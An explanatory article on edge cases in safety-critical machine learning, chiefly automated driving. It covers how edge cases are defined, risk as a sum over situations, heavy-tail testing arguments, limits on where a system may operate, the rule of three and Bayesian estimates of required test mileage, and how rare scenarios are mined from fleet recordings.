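# Handling edge cases in safety-critical machine learning through incremental deployment and empirical testing

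## What an edge case is and why rare situations carry so much risk

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect data, such as street images with the pedestrians marked, and an algorithm adjusts a model's numerical parameters until the model's outputs fit the data. A system is safety-critical when its failure can injure people or do serious damage, as with software that steers a driverless taxi, reads a medical scan or warns pilots of a collision. In service, such a system will encounter edge cases, which are situations that were rare or absent in its training data. Developers cannot test all of them beforehand, so they usually combine testing with incremental deployment, in which they release the system at small scale, watch the results and extend its use in steps.

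### Edge cases, corner cases and tail events

Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, surveyed methods for finding edge cases and found no shared definition of the term. In one common usage, an edge case is a single parameter at an extreme value, such as very low visibility, and a corner case is a rare combination of values that are each normal. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, give the example of an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. They count this corner case as also an edge case only if the combination affects the system in a new way that needs its own design work.

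Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has since adopted a simpler definition. His 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represents or omits, whether or not people find it unusual. A heavy parka is an edge case for a model trained on data collected in summer. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data had included no rain or construction zones.

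Every object in an edge case may be familiar. Koopman compares two scenes with a stop sign. In one, the sign is on a fixed pole and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it. The car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. In the other, a road worker is holding the pole, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any reasonable training set contains people, poles and stop signs, and a model might recognise all three perfectly in both scenes. The right action depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground. A high-visibility vest or roadworks can be a clue, but the roadworks may be out of sight round a corner. Testing recognition of each object separately would not reveal the problem.

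An out-of-distribution input comes from conditions other than those that produced the training data. If developers have collected data only on dry days and wet days, a road still damp after rain falls between the two sets of data, and a frozen road falls far outside both. A tail event belongs to the distribution that the developers sampled but is so rare that the sample missed it. Koopman compares this to a lottery, where the records of a million tickets will probably include no million-dollar prize, though such prizes exist. Spilled oil on a dry road is a tail event of dry-day driving. Developers who collect more dry-day data will eventually record an oil spill, but they will never record ice.

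*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) gives a mathematical definition of "corner case", its term for roughly what Koopman calls an edge case. Let x be a sensor reading, y its correct label and P the distribution of the training data. A new pair (x, y) is a corner case if P(x, y) ≈ 0. It is *semantic* if an unknown object appears in an otherwise normal scene, and *covariate* if the whole input changes but its contents are familiar, as in fog. Because the definition depends on the training data, a situation stops being a corner case once developers train on it, and the same situation can be a corner case for one system and routine for another. For example, an earlier taxonomy listed the traffic jam as an anomaly, but some commercial systems from BMW and Daimler offered automated driving only in traffic jams.

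The formula is hard to apply. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that camera and lidar data have so many dimensions that every input lies far from every other, so "covered by the training data" has no obvious meaning. Schmidt and his co-authors also exclude cases in which a single image lacks the necessary information, such as a child hidden behind a parked car.

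The definition of an edge case matters in public arguments about robotaxi mistakes. When a video of a mistake circulates, defenders tend to call the situation a rare edge case and add that no harm came of it, while others reply that it can't be rare because it happened to them. Koopman (2026) thinks both sides are arguing about the wrong thing, and that companies too often use the phrase to deflect embarrassment. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* describes a mistake involving a daily sight, a school bus with its lights flashing. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a robotaxi's software referred the question of whether it was facing such a bus to a remote assistant. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

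Koopman goes further and holds that, equipment defects aside, every mistake by a driverless car is by definition an encounter with an edge case. This definition is nearly circular, since it identifies edge cases by the failures they cause, and it gives engineers little idea where to look beforehand. But it also means that a company cannot excuse a failure just by calling the situation an edge case. Whether the company should have dealt with the situation earlier is a separate question, and how rare the situation seems to people does not answer it.

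### Risk as a sum over situations

Rarity alone does not make a situation dangerous. Risk combines the frequency of harm with its severity, and for a system that passes through many situations it is a sum:

R = Σ e(s) × p(s) × c(s)

Here e(s) is the exposure (how often the system encounters situation s per mile), p(s) is the probability that it fails in that situation, and c(s) is the severity of the result. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to estimate exposure from recordings from vehicles on the road, and crash probability and consequences from simulations.

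A rare situation can contribute more risk than a common one, as some invented figures show. Suppose a car passes a pedestrian at a crossing once a mile and fails once in 100 million such encounters, with a severity of 10. This contributes 1 × 10⁻⁸ × 10, or 10⁻⁷, to the risk per mile. Suppose the car also reaches a flooded road once in a million miles and fails half the time, with the same severity. This contributes 10⁻⁶ × 0.5 × 10, or 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is fifty times as much. Training tends to produce this pattern because it lowers p(s) most where examples are plentiful, so p(s) stays high in rare situations.

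How rare a situation seems depends on how many miles are driven. Most drivers will never see an event that occurs once in 10 million miles, but a fleet that covers a million miles a day will encounter it about every ten days.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects to treating the exposure term as a fixed property of the road, because it depends partly on the system. A car that follows too closely, for example, has to make more emergency stops. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a related gap in records of human driving. People slow down before a tight bend, so the records contain few examples of what happens when a vehicle doesn't slow down.

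Developers can also reduce total risk by limiting a system's operational design domain, the stated set of conditions (places, speeds, weather, users) in which it is meant to work. For example, a taxi service that suspends operation in snow avoids the risks of driving in snow as long as it keeps to that limit.

### Why a learned component makes this harder

Conventional safety engineering begins with a specification. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for malfunctions in electronics and software, assumes that engineers can state a component's safety requirements completely and check each stage of the design against them. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, give pedestrian recognition as an example of a task that is hard to specify completely. People understand the category partly through examples, and rules capture it only in part, which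 is why developers turned to machine learning for the task. A training set can't replace a specification because it covers only the inputs it contains, not every possible input. Salay and Czarnecki found that about half of the verification and testing methods the standard recommends, weighted by the strength of the recommendation, become inapplicable without a specification, even for a model whose workings engineers can read.

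Partial requirements are still possible. For example, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) suggests that any box a model draws round a pedestrian should be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that holds the whole person. An engineer can test this on labelled images, but the requirement doesn't define "pedestrian", so whether a person in a carnival costume counts as one depends on the judgment of the people who labelled the data.

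The other difficulty is that a model can be confidently wrong. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for a common type of neural network. The network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. Far enough from the training data, an input moving outward stays in one region, and the gap between the leading class's score and the others almost always keeps growing. The usual conversion of scores into probabilities turns a large gap into near-certainty. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that pixel values are bounded, so an image cannot move outward forever and confidence cannot rise arbitrarily close to 100%. The theorem also doesn't directly cover the road worker's stop sign, which differs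 from ordinary training images in only a few pixels. But it shows that a high confidence score is poor evidence that an input resembles the training data.

The National Academies committee describes a 5% error rate as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety standards require failure rates below one in a billion for some critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the first rate is per image and the second is usually per hour of operation. The committee still concludes that statistical learning alone essentially cannot close a gap of that size, and that designers must plan for substantial uncertainty in what the system perceives.

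### The heavy tail

There are too many kinds of edge case for developers to find and fix them all by driving. Suppose one car is subject to ten kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in 10,000 miles, and another is subject to a million kinds, each of which occurs once in a billion miles. Both cars average one surprise per 1,000 miles, so their early records would look much the same. If engineers then find and fix ten kinds in each car, the first has no surprises left, but the second still has 999,990 kinds, and its average distance between surprises has risen only from 1,000 miles to 1,000.01.

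The same comparison works for miles of testing. Assume that each kind i arrives independently at a constant rate λᵢ per mile, and that engineers repair it permanently the first time it appears. After T miles the expected rate of surprises is

Σ λᵢ e^(−λᵢT)

After 100,000 miles, the first car's rate has fallen to about one surprise in 22 million miles, while the second car's has fallen by 0.01 per cent. Halving the second car's rate would take 693 million miles and half a million successful repairs.

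Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, made the argument with figures closer to those of real road testing. Both of his examples begin with one unsafe surprise per million miles and allow a billion miles of tests. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, testers see each about ten times. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once in 100 billion miles, so testers see only 1% of them, and fixing all of those lengthens the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The heading of his next slide rightly has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", because the second result applies only if the tail is heavy, and we need data to find out how heavy it is. A real system probably has some common kinds of failure and very many rare ones, in which case its record improves quickly at first and then flattens.

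CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reported that Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a very long tail of complexity. Tesla passed that figure later in the year, but according to Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack ‘Safe Unsupervised’ FSD*, an unsupervised version still did not appear close. One company's experience is weak evidence, but the formula shows why the number was always a guess. Ten billion miles would expose nearly all of a million kinds of edge case that each occur once in a billion miles, but fewer than one in ten of the kinds that each occur once in 100 billion.

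Learning algorithms also learn little from rare events when they occur. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider training in which only a small fraction of the examples contains information about safety. The algorithm adjusts the model using an average over all the examples, and the uninformative majority adds noise. If one example in a million matters, and each example is about equally noisy, the variance of that average is at least a million times what it would be without the noise from the ordinary examples. Liu and Feng see the same problem in diagnosing rare diseases. Selecting the critical examples would help, but someone has to recognise them first, and they include near misses as well as crashes.

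The weakest assumption in the heavy-tail argument is that each repair fixes exactly one kind of surprise. Retraining on one flooded street might improve behaviour on many. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that patches don't carry over like this because a world with many dimensions has exponentially many corner cases, though it offers this as a model, not a measurement. In *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, Koopman allows that foundation models, which developers pre-train on very broad data, may handle more rare situations, but he does not expect them to make robotaxis acceptably safe on their own any time soon. A repair can also fail to fix even the problem it targets. Koopman cites a March 2026 *Wired* report on a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses.

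A commenter on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* objected that the large technology companies build very complex software by shipping it with bugs and fixing them as they appear. This is true, and it works for them because most of those bugs hurt nobody, which keeps the severity term in the risk sum small. The method works badly for systems where a single unrepaired failure can kill.

Surprises can also affect many vehicles at once. Koopman, Kane and Black give the examples of blizzards and Halloween, when a whole fleet may encounter the same unfamiliar thing on the same evening, before anyone can produce a fix. The size of the loss then depends on how many vehicles are on the road, which is one reason to start with few.

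### The order of the work

Since developers cannot list every edge case, they find as many as they can cheaply and try to keep exposure low while they look for the rest. A United Nations working party has been developing a similar method for assessing automated driving, which Op den Camp and de Gelder describe as combining simulation, track tests and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring in service. The full sequence, for a car or a system in another field, is roughly as follows.

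1. Set the limits of use, and calculate how much evidence the safety claim needs.
2. Search for unusual inputs before release.
3. Test rare situations in simulation and on test tracks.
4. Run the system on live inputs without giving it control.
5. Release it at a small scale.
6. Extend its use in steps, and after each change to the system decide which earlier evidence still counts.
7. Watch for unfamiliar inputs in service, and restrict or withdraw the system when it fails.

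## Setting the limits of use and calculating the evidence needed

### Writing the limits down

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which is designed for motorway traffic jams, is a good example of a system with a narrow operational design domain. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced it as an option for customers in Germany and said it would drive the car at up to 60 km/h while the driver did something else. "L3" means Level 3 on SAE International's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but has to take over when the system requests it.

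*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW developed the system and got it approved, and illustrates the method with a simplified specification. The example system must keep its lane and follow the vehicle ahead at up to 60 km/h in traffic jams on German motorways, by day, by night and in tunnels. The doors must be shut and the seat belts fastened. The system must not start, or must hand back control, in rain, at or before roadworks, before an exit and when the jam clears. If the driver does not respond within a set time, the car makes a controlled stop in its lane. The real product had similar limits. According to BMWBLOG, it did not work at roadworks or toll plazas, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3°C.

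Each exclusion removes a group of edge cases but also gives drivers less reason to buy the system, which cost €5,110 in Germany. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reported that BMW would drop the system from the revised 7 Series after about two years, because drivers could use it in few situations and the technology was expensive. BMW later confirmed the decision.

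Aircraft engineers write such limits as ranges of numbers. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a component for use during take-off, at speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The developers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model, so they restrict the model to sea level and above, and the rest of the component has to handle take-offs from lower altitudes. The limits can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the product is not meant for them or the specification has a mistake that will be discovered in service.

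A missing parameter is a harder mistake to notice. Kaakai and his co-authors use "novelty" to mean data that fall within every stated range but would fall outside the domain if its description were complete. For example, under a motorway specification that covers speed, rain and temperature but omits the sun's angle, driving into a low winter sun would count as normal operation.

### Scenarios and an acceptance criterion

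Engineers then divide the domain into scenarios, which Werling and colleagues describe at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in ordinary language, such as "a slower vehicle cuts in just ahead". A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 30 metres and a speed difference of 5 to 30 km/h. A concrete scenario has a single value for each quantity, such as 12 metres and 18 km/h, so a simulator can run it. (These figures are invented.) Before the final risk calculation, engineers replace the ranges with probability distributions estimated from data.

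The number of scenarios grows quickly with each added factor, so the first analysis includes only the factors that change the consequences of a mistake. Rain makes late braking more likely, but in this analysis it does not change how badly a collision at a given speed injures someone. Engineers can therefore leave rain out until they study the causes of late braking.

For a short event such as a cut-in, the rate of injury is

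λ(injury) = λ(scenario) × p(wrong behaviour) × p(collision) × p(injury)

where each probability assumes that the preceding events have happened. Engineers can use this formula backwards. Suppose that cut-ins occur once in ten hours, that half of all wrong responses lead to a collision, and that 2% of those collisions cause a severe injury. If the safety budget allows one severe injury from cut-ins in a billion hours, the car may respond wrongly to at most one cut-in in a million.

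If a scenario is too risky, the developers can improve the system or change the domain to exclude it. Excluding it usually reduces risk more, but it can also make the safety target stricter, because the system has to do better than human drivers, who may have fewer accidents in the conditions that remain.

This comparison with human drivers is a common acceptance criterion, known as a positive risk balance. In the BMW framework, it requires

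k × λ(system) < λ(human)

for each level of injury, where k is a safety factor greater than 1. Werling and his co-authors use an invented record of 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving. The human rate for severe or fatal injuries is then 150 in a billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the rate for deaths is 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The criterion excludes crashes that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. This is reasonable, but the figures for human drivers need the same exclusion, or the comparison will favour the system. The criterion also applies to an average, so a system can meet it while being worse than a human driver in some situations.

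### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a car can also behave dangerously when every part is working as designed, for example because its camera cannot pick out a grey lorry against a grey sky. ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for these hazards, was published in 2022 and divides scenarios into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
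| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers reduce Area 2 by redesigning the system or restricting its use until the known scenarios no longer lead to unacceptable risk. They reduce Area 3 by searching for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, which move into Area 2 once found. Most edge cases that matter start in Area 3. Under the standard, developers repeat this work and continue it after release, with monitoring in the field.

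The four areas are useful for organising the work, but they do not measure how much of Area 3 remains. Werling and colleagues also complain that ISO 21448 is vague about how to break an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into targets for its components, which it suggests doing at Level 3 and above.

Developers who follow UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products, write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The National Academies committee describes the safety case as covering design decisions, risk assessments, test procedures and mitigations, with evidence and reasoning for each claim. UL 4600 does not set a number of test miles or a maximum crash rate for every product, so developers must choose and defend their own acceptance criterion.

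### Human categories and the model's inputs

A safety case describes the operating domain in human terms, but a neural network receives arrays of numbers. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that the limits within which a network works well may not match human categories such as "daylight" or "motorway". They show a photograph in which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled street art on a building as a bus. A list of permitted roads and weather would not exclude that wall. The conditions that are hardest for the model may also differ from those that are hard for people, such as fog.

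Their more serious example is the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The software kept changing its classification of her and lost information about her path each time. Ryan and McDermid think that adding detail to the human description, or more training data, fixes only a few such gaps and can create false confidence. They propose probing the trained model to find out where it works, then designing safeguards for the gaps. They admit they don't know how feasible this is.

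The objection is a good reason not to treat a detailed domain as proof that the model can handle everything inside it. But drivers, operators and regulators still need limits they can check. Limits on speed and air temperature are easy to enforce because a car can measure both with simple sensors. Limits involving roadworks are harder to enforce because the car has to recognise roadworks with the same kind of perception that may fail. The National Academies committee adds that new objects will appear even when a car is inside its domain. Developers therefore also need to estimate how often the whole system fails in use.

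### The rule of three

Suppose that a system has completed n independent trials, such as miles or patients, without a mishap. If the probability of a mishap is p in each trial, the probability of this clean record is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

To find the 95% upper bound on p, we set this probability to 5%:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = ln 20 ≈ 3.00, and p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, for example, the upper bound is one mishap in 1,000 trials. The 95% means that a system with a true rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe, which would also depend on what we knew before the test.

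In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. RAND used the US figures for 2013, when 32,719 people died in traffic and Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles a year. That is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The mishap here is a death, and the required distance is

n = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

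RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, with no deaths and no important software changes. The distance required depends heavily on the type of mishap. The United States had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the equivalent claim about injuries.

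If one person dies during the test, the bound has to allow for a record of either zero deaths or one. With x = np, the condition becomes

e^(−x)(1 + x) = 0.05

The solution is x ≈ 4.74, which raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. A second death would raise it to about 578 million.

A company should also decide in advance how many miles its cars will drive in the test. Suppose it plans for 275 million miles, but one death occurs and it extends the test to 435 million. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have a 5% chance of passing at 275 million miles and about a 2.6% chance of passing only after the extension. Its total chance of passing is 7.6%, more than the 5% the test was meant to allow.

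Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that it is no worse, unless the car is far better. RAND estimated that showing a 20% improvement would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, we would expect about 54 deaths at the human rate and 43 at the improved rate, a difference that is only just statistically significant at the usual level. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises this calculation, and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo, for using the normal distribution, which can be very inaccurate when crashes are few. For example, by the same formula, one death in about 243 million miles would be enough to show that a car is safer than human drivers, but an exact calculation shows that a car no better than human drivers has a 26% chance of doing at least that well.

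All these figures assume a constant rate, independent miles, and no change in the system or its surroundings. But developers update their software often, and working out how much old evidence still counts after an update requires a separate calculation.

### Why pooled miles can mislead

A low overall rate can hide a high rate in one condition. Suppose a car drives 3 million miles without a crash. By the rule of three, its overall crash rate is at most one in a million miles. But if only 1% of those miles, or 30,000, were in heavy rain, the upper bound for heavy rain is one crash in 10,000 miles.

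Both bounds can be correct, because if 1% of the driving is in heavy rain, a crash every 10,000 of those miles adds only one crash per million miles to the overall rate. But if the car moves to a wetter city, where 10% of its miles are in heavy rain, the same evidence allows ten crashes per million miles from rain alone, which is ten times the overall bound the company may still be quoting.

To show a failure rate of one per million miles in rain, the car would need to drive 3 million miles in rain without a failure. If rain still made up only 1% of its miles, it would have to drive 300 million miles in total. The company could do much more of its driving in rain, or it could exclude rain from the operating domain, as BMW did.

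Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose estimating reliability separately for each combination of conditions. For example, rain or no rain, high or low wind, and day or night make eight situations. Their method also records the uncertainty remaining in each estimate and weights the situations by how often they occur. They report that, for an object detector trained on road images, this revealed conditions in which it performed poorly and gaps in the data, both of which a single pooled rate concealed.

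The number of situations doubles with each new yes-or-no condition. Ten conditions produce 1,024 situations, and 3 million clean miles in each would come to about 3 billion miles. Developers therefore have to group the conditions that they believe affect the system in the same way. This grouping is a judgment about the model, so Ryan and McDermid's objection applies here too.

### Adding what is known before the test

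The rule of three does not use what engineers knew about the car before testing. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible mishap rates, and updates it with the test results. But a complete prior contains many details that nobody can justify, and these can largely determine the result when the tests produce few mishaps or none.

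Conservative Bayesian inference avoids most of this problem. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied it to RAND's example in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*.

1. **State the claim.** The fatality rate is no higher than the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the assessor wants 95% confidence in this.
2. **State only the prior knowledge that evidence supports.** Here the engineers aimed for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, with a rate of ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the assessor is 90% confident that they succeeded. Nothing more is assumed about the other 10%.
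3. **Find the least favourable prior.** Infinitely many distributions fit that statement. If the test has produced no deaths, the worst one puts 90% of the probability exactly at ε and 10% just above p. A car only slightly worse than the limit is the dangerous car that a test is least likely to expose.
4. **Update it with the clean miles.** The odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by about e^(p − ε).
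5. **Solve for the distance.** The clean miles have to multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11, so n = ln 2.11 / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

The requirement therefore falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, it rises to 476 million. The method gives about the same answer as RAND's when the prior confidence is about 50%. The same inputs can also be used to calculate a confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which a stated probability of no mishap is currently justified.

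The required mileage depends heavily on the prior. The 69 million test miles serve to raise an assessor's confidence from 90% to the required 95%, so an assessor who began at 95% would need none. A regulator should examine the reasons for the assessor's starting confidence at least as carefully as the mileage.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest basing the prior on the record of similar systems. Many automated vehicles have a separate safety subsystem with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. If it contains no machine learning, engineers can check it against a complete specification by conventional methods. The starting confidence that it has no dangerous faults would be the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and turned out to have none. Clean results in simulation could raise that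 confidence.

This is a sensible source, but the evidence for driverless cars is thin because few comparable systems have been in use for long. The subsystem also has to handle the situations the learned driver gets the car into, and these can change when developers retrain the driver. Zhao and his co-authors do not claim that 90% is the right figure for any real car.

This prior can never support a claim that the car is safer than the engineering goal, however many miles it drives without incident, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that.

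A death during the test also raises the required mileage much more than under RAND's method. After a death, the least favourable prior assumes that a good car has the lowest fatality rate the assessor considers possible, which Zhao and his co-authors set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that safe would almost never have a fatal crash, so a death is strong evidence that the car is bad. Their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles after one death, compared with 435 million under the simpler calculation. In their own comparison, with 43 deaths, the conservative method requires 79 billion miles and RAND's requires 5 billion.

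Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a pessimistic prior for a different measure. For example, the worst prior for confidence that the rate is below a limit is not the worst for the expected rate, so an assessor who uses it for both can get a falsely reassuring estimate of the expected rate.

### What testing alone cannot show

In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, argued that some systems need to be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate it. Such requirements are usually called ultra-high reliability. To show that a subsystem fails less than once in a billion hours, the rule of three requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand copies running continuously would take about 340 years to reach that total.

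Bayesian statistics without useful prior knowledge gives a similar answer. If every failure rate is equally plausible at the start, then after t hours without failure the probability of another s hours without failure is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only about one chance in a million of surviving the next billion.

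*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, connects RAND's conclusion with these earlier results. Koopman, who took part, calls the RAND paper dated and says later work has explored the limits of such calculations.

The result applies only to very strict targets. For a farm vehicle in a fenced field, one failure in 1,000 miles might be acceptable, and about 3,000 miles without a failure would be enough to show that the vehicle meets this target. If testers already had 90% confidence that it fails no more than once in 10,000 miles, they would need fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles.

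For stricter targets, engineers can test the parts of a system and calculate how the whole will behave. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the camera, lidar and radar miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. A standard Bayesian estimate puts their failure probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing only the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, instead of 1,000 encounters.

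The saving depends on the camera and lidar failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, heavy spray blinds both together. The true failure probability is then at least 10⁻⁴, about nine times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters included no such case. Engineers can look for shared causes like this one, but they may miss some, especially those that arise only in rare conditions.

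### When the failure record is too coarse

Companies often keep records for other purposes, and these may count failures without describing them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines how such records affect a safety claim. Its example is a monitor that checks each action the driving software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening when it should not (a false alarm) or by allowing a dangerous action (a miss). A record that only counts failures does not show which of these occurred.

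If there have been no failures, the coarse record does not change the number of clean decisions required. After one failure, it changes the number greatly. In one case, an assessor with the coarse record needs roughly 10¹⁰ further clean decisions to regain 95% confidence, while an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10¹³. If the assessor's prior evidence sets a minimum only for the total failure rate, and not for each type, no number of clean decisions is enough.

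Knowing that a failure was a miss can lead to a more pessimistic answer than knowing only that a failure occurred. A minimum total failure rate still allows a good monitor that never misses anything and fails only through false alarms. In the worst case, this is the only kind of good monitor the assessor had allowed for. A recorded miss rules it out, so confidence falls to zero. If the record shows only "one failure", it might have been a false alarm, so some confidence remains.

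Both assessors used a method that guarantees the most cautious conclusion, but only for the evidence they put into it. The infinite requirement mainly shows that the prior evidence was too weak to rule out a strange possibility. The requirement becomes finite again with evidence that every real monitor makes at least a few errors of each type. When the record doesn't include the types of failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence.

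Decisions may not be independent, as when a car spends a whole week in easy traffic. If the calculation allows for this, the worst-case confidence in the monitor rises at first as clean results accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero, because a long run of easy conditions becomes a better explanation of the record than a reliable monitor.

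## Finding unusual inputs before release

Before its system has run at all, a team can look for edge cases by reasoning about hazards and asking people who know the work. Once it has recordings and a trained model, it can also search the recordings for unusual events, look for groups of inputs on which the model fails, and generate situations that the recordings lack. Each method misses some kinds of edge case, so the team also needs to estimate how much it has not found.

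### Hazard analysis, crash records and local knowledge

Structured hazard analysis starts from an event and works through its possible consequences. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, gives the example of a lorry driving on a motorway as another vehicle cuts in from the left. Analysts list what could follow (a front, rear or side collision, or running off the road) and the possible harms, from damage to death.

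Analysts are less likely to overlook something if they ask the same questions about every action the system controls. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a common method, uses four questions. For braking, analysts ask what happens if the car fails to brake when it should, brakes when it shouldn't, brakes too early or too late, or releases the brake too soon or holds it too long. They then look for causes. Late braking could result from a wet road, a dirty camera, or a detector that keeps changing its classification of a pedestrian, as in the Tempe crash.

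Top-down analysis can identify a dangerous situation that no recording contains, and it shows which situations matter most. But analysts find only the causes they can imagine, and few would have thought of street art that a detector labels as a bus. The National Academies committee recommends combining top-down analysis with a bottom-up study of how the collected data vary.

Crash records add situations that have already injured people. In *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (2007), Najm and colleagues sorted US police-reported crashes into 37 types by what the vehicles were doing just before the crash. The list is a good check on a hazard analysis, but it reflects the weaknesses of human drivers, such as drunkenness and fatigue, and leaves out most near misses. Incidents involving other automated systems are more useful to developers. If one company's vehicles have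 trouble with school buses, for example, other companies can easily add that situation to their own tests.

Local people know about driving habits that aren't in the traffic code. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) mentions the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver quickly turns left before oncoming traffic starts moving. It is illegal but common in Pittsburgh, and engineers working elsewhere from the written rules would probably leave it out. Expert users can also correct a specification. A cargo pilot could have told the developers of the take-off component described earlier that heavy aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4. But people are best at naming situations that are hard for people, so they may not mention inputs that are hard only for a model, such as a bright yellow jacket.

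### Searching recorded operation

A fleet records far more driving than anyone can watch, so engineers write triggers, automatic rules that pull out moments worth a closer look. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo used triggers to build a public set of rare scenarios. The rules could refer to the objects, their paths and the road layout, which Waymo's software had already labelled in each recording. The rules cover events such as a cyclist losing control nearby, a person in uniform directing traffic, an oncoming vehicle cutting across the car's path, and a flooded road. Waymo also used Gemini, Google's family of AI models, to search for unusual objects.

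In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of recordings, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those miles, about 0.03% of the original total. The published set has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. The largest groups involve intersections, debris or animals on the road, and pedestrians.

The 0.03% is the share of driving that matched the rules and satisfied the reviewers. It can't be used to estimate how many rare events the rules missed, because the reviewers saw only what the rules had selected. A team can look for missed events by reviewing a random sample of the rejected driving, but many could remain even if the sample contains none. Suppose reviewers watch 3,000 randomly chosen miles from the rejected 6.38 million and find nothing of interest. By the rule of three, up to one mile in 1,000 could still contain something, which would be about 6,400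 miles, three times as much as the reviewers kept.

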